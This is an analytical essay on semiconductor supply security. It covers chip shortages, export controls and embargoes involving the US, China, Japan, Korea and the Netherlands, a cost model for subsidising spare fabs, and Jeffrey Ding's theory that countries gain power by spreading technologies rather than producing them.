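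The Pentagon has paid for trusted production since 2004, when it began buying sensitive chips from IBM's American fabs under special security rules. It also accredits other companies that design, make or package chips. The arrangement showed that a small customer struggles to keep a secure supplier at the frontier. IBM sold its fabs in 2015 to GlobalFoundries, whose main owner was the government of Abu Dhabi, and in 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometre chips. Meanwhile, TSMC in Taiwan was making programmable chips for the F-35, America's most expensive fighter programme.

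The risk of tampering is the strongest military argument for domestic fabs, because a friendly foreign supplier or a large stockpile does not fully remove it. Even with domestic fabs, an enemy could recruit an employee, corrupt the design software or interfere during packaging, most of which still takes place in Asia. Engineers can reduce the risk from foreign fabs by having the transistors made abroad and adding the upper layers of wiring at home, so that the foreign fab never has the whole design. Miller recommends spending more on ways to detect security flaws, wherever a chip is made.

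The security argument also justifies much less capacity than governments have been subsidizing. The Defense Department is now a tiny customer, and only some of its chips are sensitive. Even if officials add chips for telephone networks and power grids, a few secure production lines might be enough. But a fab that served only the military would have too few orders for its staff to learn quickly or to cover the cost of new tools, and it would probably fall behind, as military chips did in the 1970s. The Secure Enclave programme deals with this by placing military production with Intel, whose commercial customers would have to provide most of the volume.

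## Shortages and embargoes: who gained leverage

Much of the case for domestic fabs concerns the rare years when chips, or the materials for making them, stop arriving. Several such interruptions since 2019 can be compared to see who ran short, for how long, and whether anyone who withheld supplies got something in return.

### The 2021 shortage

In 2021 carmakers in the United States, Germany and Japan stopped assembly lines because they could not get chips that cost a few dollars each. Most were legacy chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* lists among the chips in short supply microcontrollers made at 40 to 250 nanometres, the small processors that control parts such as brakes and windows, and analog chips made at up to 800 nanometres.

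Carmakers had cancelled chip orders in spring 2020, when lockdowns closed showrooms, and foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. By the time car sales recovered, fabs were running at more than 90% of capacity, so carmakers ran short of chips even though no government had cut off supplies. Bown and Wang add that American policy contributed to the shortage. Tariffs had cut chip imports from China by about half in three years, and controls on Huawei had prompted Chinese firms to hoard chips.

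Domestic fabs did not prevent the shortage, and outages at some of them briefly made it worse. In February 2021 a winter storm cut power in Texas and stopped Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs around Austin. A fire at a Renesas fab in Japan and lockdowns at packaging plants in Malaysia followed. Buyers normally held enough stock to absorb a stoppage of a few weeks, but the Commerce Department's survey of more than 150 companies found that buyers' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five.

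The usual figure for the damage is $210 billion in lost car sales, from AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021). This was a September forecast for the whole year, up from $110 billion in May. The loss of 7.7 million cars implies about $27,000 per car, for lack of a few cheap parts. Lost sales overstate the harm, though, because carmakers saved their scarce chips for expensive models and charged more for those models.

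Foundries gained the most from the shortage, since they could raise prices and choose whom to serve first. American, German and Japanese officials asked Taiwan's government to help their carmakers, but nobody demanded political concessions in exchange. A leading-edge fab in Arizona would have helped little, because it could not have made the missing chips. The CHIPS Act sets aside $2 billion of its $39 billion in factory money for legacy chips.

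### Japan's limits on chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a licence for every shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the circuit pattern; and fluorinated polyimide, a film used mainly in displays. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports. Japanese officials cited security, but the press widely saw the controls as retaliation for a South Korean court's recent order that Japanese companies compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour.

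*Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions* (Kim, 2024) reports that Japan never banned a shipment, but Korean firms prepared for a ban anyway. Its customs data show that they prepared differently for each chemical.

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports before | Imports from Japan in July 2019 | Average, July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | Up 92% | Up 10% |
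| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | Up 9% | Down 17% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | Down 83% | Down 88% |

Korean firms stockpiled chemicals that came almost entirely from Japan and switched suppliers for those they could buy elsewhere. Kim's model, in which firms can only stockpile or switch, reproduced this pattern in all three chemicals mainly from Japan's initial share. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) used different methods and also found that Japanese hydrogen fluoride sales collapsed, by 96.8% in its estimate, but found no clear effect on the other two chemicals.

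Some of the apparent diversification still relied on Japanese companies. Korean imports of photoresist from Belgium rose, but Samsung's Belgian supplier belonged to JSR, a Japanese company. Three years later, South Korea's effort to make its own materials had stalled and imports from Japan were rising again, according to a Nikkei report relayed in Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*.

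Korean chip makers kept producing throughout the controls. Makioka and Zhang do find that South Korea then imported less chipmaking equipment and exported more of it to China, perhaps because firms were moving production there. But 2019 was a bad year for memory chips, so firms would have bought less equipment anyway.

Japan's leverage came from photoresist, where its suppliers had hardly any rivals, but it never used it. In hydrogen fluoride, where buyers had a choice, Japanese firms lost most of their sales because of the threat alone. South Korea agreed in 2023 to compensate the forced labourers through a Korean foundation, which was close to what Japan wanted, and Japan lifted the controls that June. By then South Korea had a new president who wanted better relations, so the controls probably had little to do with the agreement.

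### Nexperia, a company split in two

Nexperia sells simple components such as diodes and single transistors. In 2022 it made about 100 billion of them for $2.1 billion, or about two cents each. Its headquarters are in the Netherlands and its main fabs are in Germany and Britain, but a Chinese company, Wingtech, owns it. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of its shipments came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

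In autumn 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions, citing poor governance and the risk that its technology would leave Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. China then barred Nexperia's exports from Dongguan, and within weeks carmakers were short of parts again. Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. In November China began to exempt civilian orders and the Dutch government suspended its order.

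By then Nexperia had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and the two halves of the company were operating separately. The Chinese unit found wafers elsewhere and restarted production. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion in November 2026, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain in China. *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that officials appointed by the Dutch court are looking for investors in the company but deny planning to divide it.

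Ownership turned out to be the weakest form of control. Wingtech lost control of the company it had bought, and by mid-November 2026 its shares had fallen more than 70% in the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Dutch law gave the Netherlands control of the headquarters, the patents and the European fabs, but it could not make a factory in Dongguan ship parts. China therefore had more leverage in the first weeks, even though packaging adds only about 6% of the chip industry's value. But that leverage depended on European carmakers having no approved substitute and little stock, and both sides have spent the year since then finding replacements for each other.

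### How American controls reach foreign fabs

The United States has cut off supplies more deliberately than any other country. Its export rules cover goods shipped from the United States and foreign goods that contain enough American parts. The most powerful provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers goods made abroad with American technology. Officials have tightened the rules in stages as they found loopholes in each earlier version.

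| Date | Change | Gap it left or closed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | American firms need a licence to sell to Huawei | Foreign fabs can still make Huawei's chips |
| May and August 2020 | The rule extends to foreign chips made for Huawei with American tools or software | Closes that gap |
| December 2020 | Licences required for sales to SMIC | Other Chinese fabs unaffected |
| October 2022 | Limits on advanced AI chips for all of China, on tools for its advanced fabs, and on Americans working there | Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can still sell |
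| 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan limit tool exports; the US lowers its threshold for AI chips | Nvidia had designed chips that fell just under the old one |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and on more Chinese firms | China could still buy the memory that accelerators need |

Suppose a Chinese company on the American blacklist asks TSMC to make a processor. The company probably designed the chip with software from Cadence or Synopsys, and TSMC would make it with machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Under the rule, the chip therefore needs an American licence, even if it never enters the United States. If TSMC shipped it without one, it would risk losing its American tools and the engineers and spare parts that keep them running. No advanced fab could keep operating without these, so TSMC refuses the order.

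The rule would weaken if China or Europe developed an alternative to each American tool, even if every fab in America stayed open. Tripling American fab capacity would not strengthen it.

American control also has limits. The United States needs allies because they make some tools it does not, and Bown and Wang note that controls would fail if foreign companies took over the sales. Enforcement is hard too. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made AI processors that reached Huawei through another Chinese company.

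### What the controls denied and what they encouraged

Huawei is the clearest example. In the second quarter of 2020 it sold more phones than any other company in the world. After losing TSMC as a supplier, it dropped out of the top five, and its revenue fell 29% in 2021. SMIC took over Huawei's most advanced orders but could not match TSMC's process. The limits on AI chips still keep China's computing capacity well below America's. Goujon and colleagues cite heads of Chinese AI companies who name a lack of computing capacity as a main constraint.

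Controls have also cost the American suppliers affected about $130 billion in market value, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024. Chinese buyers responded much as Korean firms had in 2019. They stockpiled the machines that only foreigners could make, and in 2024 more than a third of ASML's sales went to China. They switched to local suppliers for etching and cleaning tools, which Chinese companies sold.

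American blacklisting of Chinese companies may have helped China's toolmakers more than Chinese subsidies had. Until 2019 a Chinese fab had good reason to avoid local machines, since the losses from a worse yield would exceed the savings on the machine. After the blacklistings, fabs that bought foreign tools risked losing service on them overnight. Local toolmakers gained customers and the production experience that lowers costs. In December 2022 the US blacklisted the memory maker YMTC, which relies on Chinese tools more than its peers do.

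The controls did not necessarily backfire. China had set its self-sufficiency targets in 2015, years before the strictest rules, and would have subsidized toolmakers anyway. Chinese toolmakers have also made the least progress in lithography, where the controls restrict access most. The controls seem to have delayed China by several years in leading-edge chips, while foreign toolmakers lost part of the market for less demanding tools. Nobody yet knows how long the delay will outlast that loss.

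CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, benefited from a gap in American rules. Officials left it off the blacklist in December 2024, so it could keep buying many foreign tools. It made a profit of $18.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, during a worldwide memory boom.

### Gallium, magnets and the MATCH Act

China has responded by restricting access to its market and to materials used in chips. In May 2023 it barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's chips. After the Netherlands announced limits on exports of chipmaking tools that June, China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in high-speed and power chips. China produced 98% of the world's gallium in 2022 and supplied 54% of American imports of germanium metal between 2018 and 2021, according to figures that Bown and Wang cite. It banned exports of both metals to the United States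 in December 2024 and suspended the ban a year later during a trade truce.

A near-monopoly can give little leverage if buyers need only small amounts. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cut American GDP by about $3.4 billion, or around 0.01%. American firms use at most some tens of tonnes of gallium metal a year, so a reserve for several years would be cheap. Other countries could also resume production, since gallium is a by-product of aluminium refining and producers in Germany and Kazakhstan stopped only when Chinese prices fell.

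Rare earth magnets, which go into electric motors, gave China much more power. When it began to require licences for several rare earths in April 2025, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan had to halt some production within two months. That October it announced a rule, modelled closely on the American one for chips, that covered foreign goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. In a deal between the two governments, China then suspended its new rule, and the United States suspended one that extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. The American rule would have covered Nexperia. This is the clearest case here of an embargo, or the threat of one, winning a concession.

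Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials and say its leverage over magnets and batteries is enough to hold up American production of robots and autonomous vehicles. Using that leverage also weakens it. After China held up rare earth shipments in 2010, Japan cut its reliance on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to 60% over the next decade.

Despite the truce, Congress has moved to tighten the American rules through three bills that were attached to the annual defence bill in July 2026. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of AI chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The government still allows sales of the older H200 case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The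 Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) targets toolmakers in allied countries. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt limits like America's on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their companies' products, according to *Roundup* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The servicing limits matter most because they would reach machines that Chinese fabs have already bought, which are not useful for long without parts and engineers.

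The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that his country "will not have its policies dictated to it" and asked for the act to be removed from the defence bill. He also said the act would put European industry at a disadvantage (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). But as of 9 December, all three bills were in the House's final version of the defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). They were not yet law, and a similar measure was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

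If the MATCH Act passes, the United States would use its control over parts and software to command a chokepoint it does not own. That could close the largest remaining gap in the controls. It would also give ASML and the Dutch government a reason to replace the American parts in ASML's machines, much as the blacklist gave Chinese fabs a reason to buy from Naura.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan believe that its fabs help protect it from a Chinese attack. The journalist Craig Addison called this the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that title. The argument is that China would hurt itself by attacking, because its factories need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would have to defend Taiwan because it needs them too.

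American policy has weakened both parts. Since 2020 TSMC has been unable to make the most advanced chips for many Chinese customers, so China has less to lose. TSMC is also building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and many Taiwanese fear that the United States will care less about Taiwan once it can get chips elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Taiwan's government requires TSMC to keep its newest processes at home. The plants abroad are still far from replacing Taiwan, and in mid-2026 the chips made in Arizona were sent to Taiwan for packaging.

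A more basic objection is that Chinese leaders regard Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty and might accept very heavy losses to take it. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 although it stood to lose its largest gas customers. American naval protection could also explain the peace, since it began decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. The absence of a war since then is therefore very weak evidence that the fabs deter China.

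Some American strategists have worried instead that the fabs make Taiwan a more attractive target. In 2021 two of them proposed in the US Army War College's journal that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. The threat seems unnecessary, because a captured fab would soon stop without ASML's engineers, Japanese chemicals and American parts. A blockade alone could also stop the fabs, since Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas.

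Estimates of the cost of losing Taiwan's chips differ enormously because they cover different events. A 2021 study for the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost about $490 billion in lost electronics sales, and that permanently replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output, and a blockade about half that. In the war scenario China's economy shrank by about 17% and America's by about 7%. Those totals include losses from collapsing trade and financial markets as well as from missing chips, and fabs in Arizona could not prevent most of them. All the figures predate much of the AI boom, which has made Taiwanese chips more valuable.

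### When spare fabs are worth their price

A government that subsidizes fabs for security is buying insurance. It pays every year and collects only if supply stops. The purchase pays off on average if

p × r × m × T > c

where p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, m is the loss per month, T is its length in months, r is the share of the missing chips that the spare fabs replace, and c is the yearly cost of the subsidy.

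Spreading the 2021 estimate of $490 billion over a year makes m roughly $40 billion. If $50 billion of public money, about the size of the CHIPS Act, buys fabs that last ten years, c is $5 billion. If these spare fabs replace a fifth of the missing chips, they save $8 billion for each month of the cut-off.

A stockpile, by contrast, covers the whole gap until it runs out. Suppose a country uses $100 billion a year of the chips at risk and holds three months' worth. Advanced chips lose value quickly, so assume that interest and lost value cost 20% a year. The $25 billion stockpile then costs $5 billion a year, the same as the fabs.

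A third option is to pay half the cost of spare fabs in an allied country. We assume an 80% chance that the ally delivers when needed. The table shows how high the yearly chance of a cut-off must be for each option to pay for itself.

| Length of cut-off | Spare fabs at home | Three-month stockpile | Half share in allied fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 4.2% | 13% |
| 12 months | 5.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
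| 36 months | 1.7% | 4.2% | 1.1% |

Stockpiles are the best protection against interruptions shorter than about 15 months, and fabs are better for longer ones. If a country already has the stockpile, its spare fabs add nothing in a three-month cut-off. Allied fabs cost half as much as domestic ones, so they are the better choice if the ally is more than 50% likely to deliver. A friendly government should easily meet that threshold, but a fab in Japan or South Korea might be caught up in the same war that cut off supply.

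No one knows the chance of a cut-off, but Taiwan's foundries have had no long stoppage in the 39 years since TSMC opened. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, turns that record into a chance of 1 in 41, or 2.4% a year. At that rate, the domestic fabs are worth their cost only if a cut-off would last more than about 26 months, and the allied ones only if it would last more than 16. On these numbers, subsidies make sense as protection against the destruction of Taiwan's fabs but not against a blockade of a few months. If tension over Taiwan has pushed the yearly chance to 5% or more, the subsidies would be worth their cost for shorter cut-offs.

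The result is sensitive to its assumptions, some of which understate the value of the fabs. Scarce chips would go to their most valuable uses first, so replacing the first fifth of supply would probably prevent more than a fifth of the loss. But fabs that are already busy have little spare capacity. American fabs were nearly full in 2021, so a government order to serve domestic customers first would have diverted chips from foreign ones.

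The case for public money is weaker for legacy chips, since buyers can protect themselves by holding stock. If a car contains $500 of chips, keeping three months' supply at a yearly cost of 10% of its value adds about $12.50 per car. The 2021 shortage cut carmakers' output by roughly 9% of a year's production. If such a shortage happened once in 20 years, and carmakers lost a tenth of the sale price on each missing car, the expected loss would be about $12 per car. A reserve would roughly pay for itself even for a carmaker that ignored the harm to its workers and suppliers. That wider harm could justify a small subsidy or a rule on minimum stocks.

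The silicon shield could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would cost the world $10 trillion. If building fabs abroad raised the yearly chance of that war by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost would be $10 billion a year, twice the price of the subsidy. If it lowered the chance by the same amount, because China could no longer hope to hold the world's chip supply hostage, the subsidy would be a bargain even if the fabs never made a chip in a crisis. There is no good evidence that building fabs abroad either raises or lowers the chance of war.

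## Past technological revolutions: making a technology versus using it

Shortages and embargoes are rare, and in ordinary years a country can buy and use chips without making any. But it might slowly lose power by doing so, and in the 1980s many American policymakers thought it would. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a book review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Wellisz (2024) recalls their fear that Japan would become the leading economic power by dominating new industries such as consumer electronics and semiconductors. Japan did dominate much of both, but it never overtook the United States.

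### Two theories of how countries rise

That fear was based on an idea that political scientists call leading-sector theory. A leading sector is a new industry that grows very fast after a technical breakthrough, as cotton textiles did in Britain in the late 18th century. According to the theory, the country that dominates such industries while they are new earns monopoly profits from them and pulls ahead of its rivals.

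Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist now at George Washington University, has a different explanation. In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), he argues that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy faster than its rivals do, even if someone else invented it. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in nearly every industry, and delivers its full benefits only when other technologies and ways of working change to suit it. Ding developed the argument in a 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

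Electric power shows why such technologies spread slowly. Factories originally ran all their machines from one steam engine through shafts and belts. At first they used electric motors to drive groups of machines in much the same way, and productivity improved little. It rose once engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast interview with Ding, puts the delay before a general-purpose technology lifts a whole economy at up to four decades.

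The two theories therefore make different predictions.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When a technology shifts power | Early, while one country can still monopolise it | Decades later, once it is in wide use |
| What gives a country its advantage | Being first with inventions and exports | Using the technology in most industries |
| Where productivity grows | In a few new industries | Across the economy |
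| What governments should do | Support top researchers and keep their discoveries from leaking abroad | Train large numbers of ordinary engineers |

Ding's claim is narrower than his book's title suggests. He told ECIPE that he was explaining only how technological revolutions change which economy is the most productive, not everything about a country's rise. He relies on historians such as Paul Kennedy for the view that countries become economic leaders first and later turn that lead into military and political influence. Diffusion theory does not predict who would win a particular war or withstand an embargo.

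### Britain, the United States and Germany

Leading-sector theorists emphasise cotton in the first industrial revolution, from about 1780 to 1840. But British productivity and industrial output began to rise steeply only decades after the main cotton-spinning machines were invented, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024). Ding gives more weight to iron machinery, which spread through many industries. He says in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024) that Britain had no clear advantage in inventors, because France was producing many of the major breakthroughs too. But Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics, some of them trained at night lectures in mechanics' institutes.

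Britain's cheap coal might instead explain its wider use of iron machinery. Ding answers that the Netherlands also had access to cheap coal by the time the machinery was spreading, yet used the machinery less. This is a good reason to doubt that coal was decisive, but it does not show that mechanics were.

In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, Germany had the best claim to lead the new industries. Its chemical firms dominated synthetic dyes, and Americans sent their best chemistry students there for doctorates. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, which cut metal so precisely that workers could assemble products from interchangeable parts. American firms used these tools to make many kinds of goods, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. The economist Arthur Lewis thought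 Britain would have done well enough just by imitating German and American inventions.

The United States also had abundant land and minerals and a much larger home market than Germany, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of training engineers either. But it does show that a country could lead the world in chemistry without leading in productivity.

### Japan led in electronics, the United States in using computers

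Japan is the most useful case for judging chip policy, because semiconductors were among the industries expected to make it the leading power. Ding collects the figures that alarmed Americans at the time. American firms lost most of the DRAM market, and between 1984 and 1990 they lost market share in 35 of 37 categories of electronics. By 1990 Japan made more of the world's computers than the United States did. In a New York Times poll that year, 58% of Americans considered Japan's economic power a greater threat to their security than Soviet military power.

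Scholars drew the same conclusion. The political scientist William Thompson compared growth rates in leading sectors, using semiconductor output as his measure for electronics, and found that Japan outpaced the United States from 1960 to 1990. In earlier centuries, faster growth in such sectors had come before a change in the leading country, so Thompson named Japan as the main challenger.

Japan then stopped catching up. The table below uses Ding's figures. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The last two rows show how many percentage points service industries that use a lot of information technology, such as retailing and finance, added to yearly growth in output per worker.

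| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's GDP per head, relative to the US | 81% in 1990 | 73% in 2007 |
| Japan's total factor productivity, relative to the US | 95% in 1991 | 83% in 2009 |
| Yearly growth in Japan's total factor productivity | 2.4% in 1983–91 | 0.2% in the 1990s |
| Contribution of computer-using services, Japan | Just over 0.6 points in 1990–95 | Under 0.2 points in 1996–2000 |
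| Contribution of computer-using services, US | Just over 0.2 points in 1990–95 | Over 1.2 points in 1996–2000 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for diffusion theory. Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in the industries that produced information technology, but fell behind in the industries that used it. By the late 1990s, computer-using services were adding at least one percentage point a year more to productivity growth in the United States than in Japan. Over five years, that adds up to a gap of about 5%, which would be a substantial part of the ground Japan lost after 1991, though the two measures of productivity are not identical.

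The gap in computer use between the two countries also widened during the 1990s, and South Korea, which had contributed less to computer design than Japan, passed Japan in the share of people using computers. Japanese firms eventually found ways to use the technology more widely, and productivity growth spread to more industries after 2000. Ding estimates that Japan was by then at least five years behind.

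Ding traces the difference to training. American universities awarded more than three times as many computer science degrees in 1989 as in 1979. The University of Tokyo got a separate computer science department only in 1991, 26 years after Stanford. Japan's education ministry controlled universities tightly, and Japanese curriculum reforms in 1997 and 2007 followed American models that were six years old. The United States could also hire programmers from abroad.

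One of the main figures supporting this explanation is weaker evidence than it seems because it doesn't adjust for population. In 1995, 68% more people entered computer professions in the United States than in Japan. But the United States had slightly more than twice Japan's population, so Japan was adding about a quarter more computer specialists per head. By 2001, the American inflow was nearly three times Japan's, or about 30% more per head. Ding himself says in an interview about robots that such comparisons should adjust for population. The United States may still have had more experienced programmers per head in 1995, because its boom in computer science degrees began in the 1970s, but yearly inflows don't measure that.

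### Other reasons for Japan's slowdown

Ding acknowledges that a country can fail to overtake another for many reasons, so he treats the Japanese case mainly as evidence against leading-sector theory, since Japan met that theory's conditions and did not become the leading power. He claims the case gives only modest support to his own theory.

The timing further limits that support. Japan's productivity growth collapsed at the start of the 1990s, but computers did not noticeably speed up American growth until about 1995. In the first half of the decade, computer-using services contributed more to growth in Japan than in the United States. Japan's initial stall fits better with the crash in property and share prices and the cut in bank lending that followed. In a slump, firms also keep machines and workers they are not fully using, which lowers measured productivity even if their technology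 is as good as before. Slow diffusion better explains why the gap widened after 1995 than why Japan failed to close it in 1991.

In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang says he thinks Japan was always too small. It had about a third of the American population, he says, so it would have needed three times the American income per head to match the size of the American economy. He also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform. Its economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, and at 3% it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion.

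Ding replies that Japan had about half the American population and that power depends on a combination of economic size and efficiency. He notes that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. These figures cannot use the same prices, because a country with half as many people and 85% of the income per head would have an economy about 43% as large. The 71% probably comes from converting yen into dollars at the very high exchange rate of the mid-1990s. So Kang is right that Japan was nowhere near overtaking the United States in size, but it did come close in productivity, which is what Ding set out to explain.

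Defenders of leading-sector theory argue instead that the leading sector changed. In the 1990s profits moved from memory chips and televisions to microprocessors and software, where Intel and Microsoft set the standards, so perhaps the United States won by dominating the new sector. Ding objects that a few successful companies do not make a whole economy productive. He adds that Microsoft and Intel often withheld their plans from other companies, which slowed the use of microelectronics in industries such as cars. The productivity figures support him, because Japan kept pace in industries that produced information technology but fell behind in industries that used it.

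Another possible explanation is that American military orders gave the country's firms an early lead in computing. Ding thinks this mattered little by 1960, noting that in 1955 demand for Bell's transistors from two telephone networks was nearly ten times that from all military projects. But that figure covers one company's product, and the government was still buying about half of all American semiconductors in 1960. Ding's better argument is that Japan captured many of these markets decades later, so the early orders had not secured a permanent lead in production. The Pentagon may have done more lasting good by funding strong university computer science departments from the 1960s, which trained people to use computers.

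### Three cases and the problem of hindsight

Ding has three cases, each with several plausible general-purpose technologies. For the first industrial revolution, his candidates include iron machinery, the steam engine and the factory system. Someone who already knows that Britain won can pick the technology that Britain used most widely and call it decisive. The Japanese case is less open to this problem because information technology is the key technology under both theories.

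The reviewer Daniel Drezner calls the theory "purely retrospective in its utility" because governments cannot tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Twenty-five years ago, many people expected nanotechnology to be one. Ding replies that patents offer some early signs, since inventors in many fields refer to a technology with wide uses. These signs may help governments rank technologies, but governments cannot use them to predict how long a technology will take to spread.

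Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make a similar complaint about institutions. They want a description of effective training systems that does not depend on knowing which countries succeeded. Ding accepts that the form of training has varied, from night lectures to computer science degrees, but says its function has always been to give many people the relevant engineering skills. His book also tests the link between software skills and computer use across a larger group of countries. That test can support this step of his argument, but not the next step, from computer use to national power.

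Drezner also thinks the theory leaves out politics. Part of Ding's reply is that policies to spread technology help many people a little, so nobody lobbies hard for them, whereas policies for a single sector have a concentrated group of winners. The CHIPS Act, for example, provided money for fabs, but it only authorised an expansion of a federal programme that helps manufacturers adopt new technology, and left later budgets to pay for it. Rob Atkinson, founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, complained on an ITIF podcast that the expansion never happened.

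### Could the United States have done without making chips?

The Japanese case does not show that a country can give up making chips, because the United States never did. It lost most of the memory market but kept its lead in microprocessors, chip design and software. Both countries made many kinds of chips, but the United States used computers better.

Losing memory chip production did little visible harm to the rest of the American economy. American companies bought their memory from Japan and later from South Korea, while the country's productivity growth accelerated. When Washington tried to help its chip makers with a price floor in 1986, American computer makers had to pay more for memory. On this evidence, protecting the producers of a general-purpose technology can slow its spread at home.

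The United States could buy freely partly because its suppliers were allies that relied on American protection and customers. Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign suppliers can prevent a country from spreading a technology, and they cite recent disruptions to East Asian chip supply chains. Ding does not address the question in his roundtable reply. In The New Bazaar he argues that countries need to be open to trade because even the most advanced economies get most of their productivity improvements from abroad. His argument gives governments a reason to want access, but it doesn't tell them what to do if they lose it.

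The Soviet Union is the nearest historical example of a great power without such access, and it used computers badly. But its planned economy also gave factories little reason to adopt new methods, so we can't tell from this case how much the embargo mattered on its own. Ding emphasises the economic system in the China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, where he says the Soviet Union could pioneer inventions but lacked the market processes to spread them.

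In the same interview, Ding criticises American controls on AI chips as an attempt to monopolise innovation. But the controls can also restrict use, since companies need chips to run AI systems as well as to develop them. The diffusion argument therefore does not rule out chip controls, but it implies that their effect depends on how much they slow the spread of AI through the other country's economy and how much they harm the country that imposes them.

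### How armed forces adopt new technology

The first country to make a weapon will not necessarily use it well. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a military innovation, a country or armed group needs both enough money to buy or build the technology and the ability to change how it recruits, trains and fights. A government that cannot afford the technology may rely on an ally instead, and one that can afford it may still not adopt it if the organisational change is too great.

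The four cases in Horowitz's book are aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, battleship fleets and suicide terrorism. Carriers are very expensive and require a navy to reorganise around aircraft. A suicide attack costs little, but many groups find it hard to accept the change in methods. Neither of Horowitz's two conditions requires a country to produce the technology at home, since it may buy what it needs. His theory also fits the Pentagon's experience with fast chips in the 1980s, when American firms could make them but weapons programmes were slow to use them.

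Organisational capacity is hard to measure, however. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to judge their flexibility, reasoning that older organisations resist change. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, argue that size would be a better guide. If researchers cannot agree beforehand on how to measure organisational capacity, they risk finding it wherever adoption succeeded.

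Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, apply the idea of general-purpose technologies to war, using electricity as their main case. Its effects were scattered and gradual, Ding told ITIF, although late-19th-century writers had imagined electric rays that could sweep a battlefield. In the Franco-Prussian War, the French used searchlights during the siege of Paris, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet had electrical instruments for aiming and firing a ship's guns together from a central position. During the First World War, Britain tracked German submarines by intercepting their radio signals. No single device decided the balance of power, and electricity's full effect took many decades.

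Electricity also helped armies indirectly, by making the factories that supplied them more productive. Ding and Dafoe apply the diffusion argument to military power, citing research on hundreds of battles from 1898 to 1987 which found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

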